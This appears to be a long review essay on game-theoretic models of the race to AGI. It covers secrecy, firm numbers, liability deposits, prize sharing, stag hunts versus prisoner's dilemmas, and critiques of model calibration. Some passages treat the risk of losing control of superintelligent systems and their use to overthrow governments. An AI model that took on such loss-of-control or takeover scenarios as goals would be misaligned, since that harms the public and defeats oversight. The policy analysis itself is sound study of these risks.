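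Decisiveness can rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their findings on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb would require, and the Manhattan Project grew to 0.4 per cent of American output by 1944. If other technologies follow this path, disclosure would be most useful early in development and most dangerous near the end.

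Emery-Xu and his co-authors take their evidence on secrecy from the Cold War. The Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles in the late 1950s, and the American air force privately expected it to have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Openness had a similar effect when the two sides were close. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led the United States to speed up its satellite programme. These cases fit the model, but they were picked to illustrate it, and building missiles quickly is evidence of urgency more than of neglected precautions.

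In both models, states choose their level of safety once, before the race, while the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any moment. Secrecy is then harmful for a new reason. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it becomes to break away from mutual restraint. Knowing a rival's position helps most when a firm still has time to react.

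### Scarce resources and too many firms

AI companies have to divide their money, chips and researchers between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. In the model, speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

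The model also has a critical market size, below which reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firm that does it. With more firms than this, the expected payoff is negative and the firms race anyway. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 200 if doom occurs, whether or not it took part, and the probability of doom is 40 per cent whoever wins. Reaching AGI first is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, while a firm whose rival gets there first can expect −80. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, a firm is better off by 60 if it is first. Models of timing contain a similar trap, such as the "suicide region" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

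This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development. In an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may sincerely want regulation, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that exaggerates the danger or wants rules that hurt smaller rivals would behave the same way, so this behaviour doesn't show that the market has passed the critical size.

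Market size also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can do more work on both safety and speed. Limiting access to chips in such a market could therefore make AGI less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project, or a firm's credible commitment to go slowly, can help in some conditions. Mergers would reduce the competition that usually benefits customers, so the case for them depends on how large the danger is.

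### What changes when several developers succeed

In these models, the race to AGI ends when one developer gets there. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. But if several companies finish and sell dangerous systems, the precautions of all of them matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. The race became more dangerous as the loser's weight increased, because each state got less of the benefit from its own precautions and the loser was usually the weaker and less careful state.

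*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each build a version of a dangerous technology and choose how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make a player stronger in the competition that follows, while the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone has chosen. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival can therefore loosen its restrictions slightly and gain strength without adding any risk. In any equilibrium without random choices, all players end up equally lax, however differently they feel about the danger. How strict they can remain depends on the player most willing to risk catastrophe for victory. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the risk alone.

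Polborn finds that a rivalry between two players tends to be the worst case. The benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players, and this falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five. With more players, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, but catastrophe would be about as bad for each of them. According to his formula, two players are the worst case as long as the most reckless one values victory less than it fears catastrophe. This comparison holds that player's preferences fixed, but a larger group is more likely to include someone even more reckless, and one such player is enough to leave all the others worse off.

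A year later, Polborn and his two co-authors concluded that more firms make the race riskier. The two results are compatible because the models differ in what a new competitor changes. In the joint model, more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, and each must split its share between safety and speed. In Polborn's own model, restraint uses no resources, and a new competitor mainly makes any small advantage less decisive. Which model better fits the AI industry depends on whether a new company draws chips and researchers away from existing ones or brings new money into the field, and on whether the first company to reach AGI would shut out the others.

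### Safety that costs no speed, and danger that nobody chose

A racing developer has no competitive reason to skip a precaution that doesn't slow it down. Some safety work may be like this, because an AI company can take computing power for safety research from the part that serves customers instead of from research on new capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates how much this could reduce the risk of catastrophe during a takeoff, a period when AI speeds up its own development. In a scenario where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, shifting computing power this way cuts it to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research.

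Safety would still mean less service for customers in the meantime. Gan takes the lab's computing power as given, but a real company that serves its customers badly may have less money for its next data centre. That could slow its development somewhat.

Racing can also raise the danger even when no one cuts precautions. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each put a fixed 5 per cent of their computing power into safety and choose only how much to put into capability research. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and lowers the hazard at every later stage. When the labs race, they get through the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent. If the labs keep racing but each raises its safety share to 25 per cent,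 the chance falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent.

By these figures, lost time does far more damage than low spending on safety. Much of that gap comes from Gan's inputs. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as a scenario. He also assumes that safety learning would continue at half its normal rate without dedicated computing power, so knowledge grows with time alone. If it grew much more slowly, delay would help less and could even do harm, because people would live for longer with AI systems that were already dangerous.

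*Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses how states can similarly deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. When the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off using the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. When hostility is strong, the laggard may use it even while behind.

The early history of nuclear weapons shows that a developer's caution can offer little protection against a risk it misunderstands. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, would not go ahead if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn objects that nobody could have known the risk so precisely, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. Their model was right, but an early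 hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times its calculated yield because its designers had treated one form of lithium as nearly inert. If Compton's physicists had made a comparable mistake, his strict limit would have given no protection, but more time to check the calculations might have.

### When regulation helps

In *Racing to the Precipice*, speed is useful only for beating rivals, so the teams as a group would always do best by choosing complete safety. If people benefit from having a technology sooner, the best choice for the group may involve some risk. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines this possibility in a race of many rounds. Developers compete in pairs, earn a small income each round and a large prize at the end, and tend to copy whichever strategies have earned the most. An unsafe developer avoids the cost of precautions and works *v* times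 as fast as a safe one, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its winnings.

When the prize is close, it outweighs everything else, so a few payoffs determine the results. If the prize is worth 1 and payoffs are measured per unit of time, two safe developers get 1/2 each on average. Two unsafe developers also share the prize, but they reach it *v* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*, so each gets *v*(1 − *p*)/2. If *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*, the developers do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe.

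Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only under a stricter condition, which is that it earns more than unsafe behaviour when a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of opponent. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize and gets *v*(1 − *p*), while the safe one gets almost nothing. The condition therefore holds only if 1/2 is greater than 3*v*(1 − *p*)/2, or *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*).

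If skipping precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk that carelessness ruins them are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough that developers become safe without regulation. Between the thresholds, they would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over, and regulation can improve the result. Below 0.33, they are better off if all take the risk, and Han and colleagues warn that imposing safety rules there would reduce welfare. The middle range grows when more than two teams compete in each race, since a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones.

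Some developers in the model start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. They make little difference in a short race, and the thresholds stay the same. If the prize is far away, everyday income counts for more and safe strategies usually spread without help. Han and his co-authors also find conditions in which developers become more cautious than is good for them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* puts human players in a similar race.

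The warning against regulation depends on whose welfare counts. Han and his co-authors measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, and in their main model a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. Their conclusions for short races still hold when competitors share the damage, but they do not count harm to people outside the race. If an accident also harmed the public, safety rules would become worthwhile at a risk level below 0.33, and that level would fall further as the harm to outsiders grew. Developers would not change their behaviour, because their own payoffs would be the same.

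## The case that a shared danger does not stop early deployment

In several recent models, rivals may release a risky system early even when a disaster would ruin them too. This goes against the usual advice, which is to wait if more time would show whether the system is safe. That advice gets stronger as the possible damage grows.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a single firm has a new product with a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 100 a year. An unsafe one costs the firm 100 in the year of its release, and the firm then withdraws it. If the firm releases now, it expects to lose 10 in the first year (0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 100). It sells the product in the second year only if it proved safe, which adds an expected 45 and brings the total to 35. If the firm instead spends the first year on a test that catches every unsafe product, it misses a year of sales but never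 pays for an accident, and it expects to earn 45, which is 10 more than if it releases now.

The example follows the single-firm benchmark model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), in which the test can miss some unsafe products. With the figures above, the firm should wait if the test catches more than about 82 per cent of them, and otherwise release the product and see what happens.

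Releasing a technology to learn from it makes sense only if the firm can stop the harm once it appears. Joshua Gans (2024) studied how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. According to Choi and colleagues, he found that the case for delay depends on how people learn about the harms and whether they can reverse them. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society can learn about the risks over time, it should adopt slowly at first and then faster. They also find that when the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, society should adopt a technology more slowly if it promises faster growth. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a developer that learns both by scaling up and by letting time pass, and that may not bear all the harm it causes. They recommend that a regulator cap how fast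 the developer can scale up and adjust the cap as new information arrives.

If the firm has a competitor, it may lose some of its second-year sales by waiting. If it would lose more than 22 per cent of them, the payoff from waiting falls from 45 to below 35, the payoff from releasing now. The firm should then release now, even though the product is as dangerous as before and the test is still perfect.

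### A disaster that hits the winner and the loser alike

The finance scholar David Tan takes this reasoning to its extreme in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players compete to deploy AGI. With probability *π* the system is safe and the first to deploy wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*, including the one that held back. Deploying costs *I*. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

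leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the system is safe with a probability of 80 per cent, deploying costs 8 and a catastrophe costs each player 200. A player would rather lead than follow once the prize is worth more than 10, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 60. Values in between form the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 50, for example, the leader's expected payoff is −8 and the follower's is −40, so each player would still rather lead. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the damage doubles to 400, the lower limit stays at 10 but the upper limit rises to 110.

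Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. If a player believes its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, going first lowers the expected damage by 10 per cent of 200, or 20. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the player would go first even if there were no prize. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium and finds the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. The premium grows with *D*, so the player most afraid of a catastrophe may be in the greatest hurry. Both players can believe that their own system is safer, although at most one can be right.

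The argument's weak point is its assumption that if one player waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system now. It leaves out the case in which neither deploys. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, and the value needed to justify a first strike rises with the damage. With the same numbers, that value would be 60, or 110 if the damage doubled. The two cases differ because a country that waits in the standoff expects its rival to wait too.

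If both players in the AGI race can wait, and each gets 0 when they do, they are in a stag hunt. With the same prize of 50, and an even chance of being first if both try to deploy, a player should wait if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. If the damage doubles to 400, that threshold falls to one-quarter. In this game, a larger catastrophe makes restraint easier because a player that deploys alone risks more.

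Waiting could also be worth more than 0. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe system rises with time spent on safety research. If four years of research bring that chance to 80 per cent, another four would bring it to 96 per cent and raise the leader's expected payoff from −8 to 32. But the model compares payoffs at a single moment, so it omits this gain from the decision. Tan leaves valuing the option to wait to later work.

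Tan acknowledges a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the first-mover advantage. He replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas his players are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. His result is therefore best read as applying to players who have already concluded that nobody else will wait.

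### Warning shots, deposits and shared prizes

Tan doubts the common view that a smaller AI disaster would frighten developers into cooperating. Such a disaster might raise everyone's estimate of *D*, but *D* does not affect the choice between leading and following, and a higher *D* could speed up the race through the saviour premium. Developers would also learn that their systems are less safe than they thought, which does matter in the model. If their estimate of *π* fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the prize that triggers deployment would double from 10 to 20. That increase is small compared with 60, the prize at which deploying becomes worthwhile at the original level of safety. Tan allows that a disaster could have a larger effect if it led governments to change the payoffs.

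Tan proposes making the leader alone liable. A developer would post a large deposit before deployment and lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. It must pay beforehand because nobody could collect damages after a global catastrophe. In his formula, a deposit of 2*D* makes the leader act as if it bore both players' losses. With *D* at 200, a deposit of 400 raises the trigger from 10 to 110, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players together. A deposit of 100 raises it to 35.

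Tan admits that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive. But in his formula, the leader loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20 per cent chance in this example. Under the rule as he describes it, a developer without a certificate loses the deposit whether or not the system is safe, so a deposit of 80 would be enough.

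Heavier liability can also discourage useful products. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. Choi and colleagues recommend less than full liability for this reason. A firm ignores the part of the damage it doesn't pay for, but it also ignores the benefit to its customers. The two distortions offset each other when the firm's liability is *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is now the total damage to society and *C* is what customers gain for each unit of profit. If customers gain as much as the firm, the firm should pay for half the damage.

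The other way to raise the trigger is to share the prize. With the numbers used above, promising the follower about 45.5 per cent would raise it to 110, as the deposit of 400 does. A promise of 20 per cent would raise it only to about 17. At 50 per cent, neither player has any reason to go first. Such a promise would be hard to enforce. Tan sets the follower's share near zero because he expects whoever builds AGI first to dominate everyone else, and a winner that powerful could refuse to share.

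### Fear of missing out, and waiting for someone else to try

The players in Tan's model learn nothing from each other's experience. Choi and colleagues allow for such learning by putting two firms in the two-year example. If both release in the first year, they split the market and any profit or loss equally. If only one releases that year and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other enters. The two products may also share flaws, since many AI systems build on the same few underlying models. If they do, one firm can learn about its own product from the other's release.

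In the table below, the first firm keeps 70 per cent of the market, and the products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is.

| One firm's expected profit | Both wait | Both release | It releases alone | It waits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **55% risk, test catches every unsafe product** | 22.5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| **55% risk, test catches 95%** | 19.8 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
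| **62% risk, test catches 75%** | 5.4 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 11.4 |

In the first row, a firm that expects its rival to wait should wait (22.5 against 21.5), and a firm that expects its rival to release should release (17.5 against 13.5). There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release, and both firms prefer the first. Choi and colleagues call the second a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. The game is a stag hunt with strategic complementarity, because the rival's release raises a firm's gain from releasing from −1 to 4. A firm will wait only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will wait.

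The second row is a prisoner's dilemma. The slightly worse test lowers the value of waiting to 19.8, so each firm does better by releasing, whatever the other does. A larger first-mover advantage has the same effect. With a perfect test, both firms would wait if the first firm to release kept only 60 per cent of the market. If it kept 80 per cent, a firm would earn 26 by releasing alone and 9 by waiting alone, so both would release.

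In the third row the firms release too little. Each would earn 7 if both released immediately, since their test is poor and they would learn quickly from the market whether the products are safe. But if only one releases, it earns 2.6 while the other earns 11.4 by watching. Neither wants to go first, so both wait and earn 5.4 each.

The balance between these problems shifts as the technology gets more dangerous. In an example where the first firm gets a 70 per cent share and an unsafe product loses as much as a safe one earns in a year, both firms release immediately if the risk is below 50 per cent, and would do so even if they coordinated. Between 50 and about 58 per cent, competition can cause premature release. Between about 58 and 73 per cent, the typical problem is that each firm waits to learn from the other's experience. Above about 73 per cent, neither firm releases in the first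 year, whether they compete or coordinate. In the two middle ranges, the outcome also depends on the quality of the test and how similar the products are. These ranges assume that firms settle on the better equilibrium when there are two. If they don't, fear of missing out can cause premature release well into the third range.

That fear depends heavily on assuming that rivals split the cost of an accident along with the market. In the first row, releasing alone costs a firm 10 in the first year, but if both release, it costs each only 5. If an unsafe release instead cost each firm the full 100, however few customers it had, two firms that both released would each expect to lose 10 over the two years, and waiting would be better whatever the rival did. Fear of missing out therefore explains the release of faulty products, where the damages a firm pays depend on its sales, more convincingly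 than the release of a technology that could cause a catastrophe and destroy both firms.

"Too little" release here means less than would maximize the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues show that if the damage to society is very large and the two periods count about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early. Each firm's wish to let the other take the risk would then protect the public. They also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and carry on. After an irreversible catastrophe, the firms would have no second period in which to use what they had learned.

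### The contest for the prize and the danger each laboratory ignores

In Tan's model, a player that holds back does not reduce the danger, because its rival deploys anyway. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs whose AI systems each add to a common hazard. A lab can reduce that hazard by slowing down, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before its system becomes more capable. Delay is worth more when the hazard is greater, so danger restrains these labs to some extent. A high enough risk also rules out perpetual racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

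Gan asks how much safety a lab must gain before it accepts one more month of delay. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a month's delay costs 0.25 per cent of whatever the lab hopes to earn. If all three labs slow down together, that is the only cost, so they should keep slowing down as long as another month reduces the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) by at least 0.25 percentage points.

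A lab that slows down alone also loses another 2.5 per cent a month because it becomes less likely to win the commercial prize. This first force, the contest, brings its total loss to 2.75 per cent a month. The second force, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that the lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, since the other two labs bear the rest. It therefore demands three times as much safety in return for slowing down, or about 8.3 points a month.

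| | Safety gain required for a month's delay (points) | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| **Contest only** | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| **Ignored danger only** | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

The common rule in the last row is the single research share that would be best for the labs as a group. All four rows assume that each lab puts 5 per cent of its computing power into safety. Gan also reports a lower risk of 4.1 per cent, but this requires both a common rule and a safety share of 25 per cent. The comparable risk for labs that race with the same safety share is 53.6 per cent.

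The contest's share of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. Neither order is correct, because the forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger triples the weight it gives to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

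The answer matters for policy because sharing the prize weakens the contest, while liability makes labs count more of the danger they create. If racing carries a 75 per cent risk, ending the contest slows the labs more than making each lab count all the danger it creates. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk, making each lab count all that danger slows them more, and the contest explains 44 per cent of the gap on average.

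One lab can reduce the risk only a little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace the common rule would set, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring. By the same reasoning, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

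### Publishing every finding

Open publication removes both forces in Gan's model. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all labs work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, which ends the contest. Each lab's research also advances all the systems together, so its share of the added danger is proportional to its share of the benefit from arriving sooner. The labs then slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule.

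Publishing findings differs from the disclosure that Armstrong and colleagues warned about, which was telling rivals how far along a lab is. That can alarm rivals, whereas sharing the findings removes the lab's lead. But the result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. A delay gives the publishing lab a head start, and research kept private brings the contest back. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings too.

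The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes a more limited version. Companies would put a minimum share of their computing power into safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this share to improve capabilities would pay the full cost of research that its competitors could use, so regulators would not have to judge which research was really about safety. The group is more hesitant about publishing all American AI research without an international agreement.

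### How far the calibration can be trusted

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the number of companies from the same proposal, along with a risk of about 40 per cent if the government capped the danger each company could create. The AI Futures Project said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe, and offered these numbers "for the sake of example".

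Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would bring the same fall from 75 to 40 per cent, and he uses that fall to set how quickly safety knowledge grows in his model. But besides allowing more time, the AI Futures Project's cap would push companies to choose safer designs, monitor their systems more closely and withdraw any that misbehaved. If those measures account for part of the fall, Gan overstates the benefit of a month's delay. His main contrast still holds after a moderate correction. If safety knowledge grows a quarter more slowly, the risk is 89 per cent with racing and 7.4 per cent under the common rule.

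The strength of the contest has less support. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make this their best choice. He did not measure how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning. Discounting and ignored danger explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, so the model attributes the rest to the contest by construction. If labs race for some other reason, such as believing that the risk is much lower than 75 per cent, the model attributes that to the contest too.

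The fit fails if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because delay then adds so little safety that labs would put more than half their computing power into research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for a catastrophe, though they were asked about the general case, and a takeoff at full speed should be more dangerous. Lab leaders who share those estimates may be hurrying for reasons other than the prize.

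The fit also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, where no strength of contest makes a research share of 50 per cent a stable choice. This is a serious limit because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. A short takeoff packs the same total danger into less time, so each month spent at a dangerous stage adds more risk, and hurrying through can look attractive. With the strength Gan found for an 18-month takeoff, labs facing a takeoff that would take 9 months at the usual research share put 95 per cent of their computing power into research and finish in 7 months, with a 77 per cent risk. The common rule would stretch that takeoff to 63 months and cut the risk to 9.8 per cent.

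## The case that rivals can hold back without an enforcer

Tan's players race because each assumes the other will deploy. Several writers argue that AI competition is often a stag hunt instead, in which rivals need assurance that others will hold back more than they need an enforcer.

### When building alone is a bad bet

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares AI with three games. In the first, an ordinary arms race, each player can spend 1 on weapons, and a player with more weapons than the other takes all of the other's property, worth 10, so building weapons is better whatever the other player does. In the second, building any weapons destroys both players' property, so nobody has a reason to build them, even if somebody else is about to. Grace compares this to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty.

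The third game is halfway between the first two. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both players lose everything, and otherwise the arms race proceeds as before. On average, a player who builds alone loses 1, and a player who holds back while the other builds loses 10. If both build, each loses 6 on average, and if neither builds, neither loses anything. Each player should therefore do whatever the other is doing.

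A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, turns this into a general condition. Two sides can each build superintelligence or pause. A side that builds it first and keeps control gains *W*, and the other side loses the same amount. With probability *p* the winner loses control of its system, which costs each side *D*. If both pause, both get 0. A side that builds alone can therefore expect

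(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*,

which is less than 0 once *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent, because a country that has given up building has nothing to retaliate with. In this model, the threshold is 50 per cent only for someone who thinks doom is as bad as winning is good. If they think doom is twice as bad, the threshold is 33 per cent. Some people may come close to weighing the two equally. One reader of the essay pointed out that a decision-maker who expects superintelligence to end ageing might believe they will die unless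 it is built quickly, and live almost indefinitely if it is.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar dividing line for two countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. Suppose accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of reaching AGI first from 50 to 80 per cent, and coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, so the expected gain from accelerating is 30. If the catastrophic risk from accelerating lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 30, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers it by more, mutual caution is also an equilibrium. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, and finds that cumulative existential risk could create conditions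 for cooperation.

The fact that companies are racing does not show that racing is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities rushing to bring in wooden horses before their enemies bring in theirs, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city learns nothing about what is inside its own horse by watching its neighbours do the same.

### How sure each side has to be

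Above the threshold, as in any stag hunt, a side's best choice depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to its rival pausing. Assume that if both build, each has an even chance of winning, and that *p* is the same whether one side builds or both do.

If the rival pauses, pausing is better than building by *pD* − (1 − *p*)*W*. If the rival builds, the danger is there anyway, but joining in turns certain defeat into an even chance of victory, which is worth (1 − *p*)*W*. A side should pause when the first amount, weighted by *q*, is at least as large as the second, weighted by 1 − *q*. This simplifies to

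*q* ≥ (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*).

The table sets *W* at 1, losing at −1 and doom at −9.

| One side's expected payoff | *p* = 5% | *p* = 11% | *p* = 20% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **It builds alone** | 0.50 | −0.10 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| **It pauses alone** | −1.40 | −1.88 | −2.60 | −5.00 |
| **Both build** | −0.45 | −0.99 | −1.80 | −4.50 |
| **Confidence needed to pause** | none is enough | 90% | 44% | 11% |

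At a 20 per cent risk of doom, the confidence a side needs that its rival will keep a truce is 0.8/1.8, or about 44 per cent. At 11 per cent, just above the threshold, it is 0.89/0.99, or about 90 per cent. At that level of risk, a side loses only 0.10 by breaking a truce that its rival keeps, but 0.89 by keeping one that its rival has broken. A treaty that both sides prefer to a race can therefore collapse if one side has a fairly small doubt that the other will comply.

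The essay correctly notes that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does raise how confident a side must be that its rival will hold back. If the harm from losing is 5 instead of 1, a side that puts the risk of doom at 20 per cent must be 71 per cent sure of its rival's restraint, up from 44 per cent. In Grace's third game, where being conquered is as bad as being destroyed, a player must be 80 per cent sure that the other will hold back, even though building carries a 50 per cent chance of doom.

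Each additional rival makes it harder to be sure that all of them will pause. If four rivals are each 90 per cent likely to pause, and decide independently, the chance that all four do is 66 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think states need less trust to hold back. They start from two assumptions usually made by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in command of it could use it to overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer that neither build it, which puts them in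 a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

In their illustration, two states get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is more than one in nine. This is why they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

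One of their own examples sets a much stricter condition for waiting. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and it considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction. Waiting is therefore twice as likely as building to lead to the worst outcome, so a government that puts its own survival first will build. To wait, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build it. The other dangers of building would lower that figure, to 75 per cent if war and domestic upheaval added 15 points to the risk.

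How sure a state can be that its rivals are complying depends partly on what inspectors can see. According to Katzke and Futerman, treaties work best for weapons that are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and play little part in the rest of the economy, because inspectors can then check compliance without learning other secrets. They think AI in general meets neither condition but a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites could spot. They concede that scattered or smaller training runs would make control harder. Their distinction also depends on superintelligence needing a separate project. If companies reach it by improving the general-purpose systems they already sell, inspectors will struggle to tell where permitted work ends.

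Katzke and Futerman expect little need for formal enforcement, partly because any state that cheated would risk a war. The rival would then be the enforcer, and would have to notice the cheating in time.

### Whose estimate of the danger

So far both sides have had the same *p*. If their estimates differ, one confident rival is enough to start a race, even if the other expects it to end badly. Suppose A puts the risk at 20 per cent and B puts it at 5 per cent. Being the only one to build is worth 0.5 to B, so B will build regardless of what A does. A should then build too, because it expects to lose 1.8 by building and 2.6 by waiting.

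Suspicion alone can have the same effect. Suppose both sides put the risk at 11 per cent, but each sees a 15 per cent chance that the other's estimate is below 10 per cent. Neither can then be more than 85 per cent sure that the other will pause. Each needs to be 90 per cent sure before it will pause, so both build, although both would have kept a truce. Abraham and colleagues therefore make cooperation depend on common knowledge of the danger, meaning that each side knows the other sees it, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

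Real estimates of the risk of doom fall on both sides of the threshold. Grace and Gan both cite a median estimate of 5 to 10 per cent among AI researchers, which is no higher than the threshold in the example. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites the views of AI company heads as encouraging. Amodei and Musk have given figures of 10 per cent or more, while Altman and Hassabis have said only that the risk is not zero. But a leader who puts the risk at exactly 10 per cent, and thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, would pause only if certain that the rival would too.

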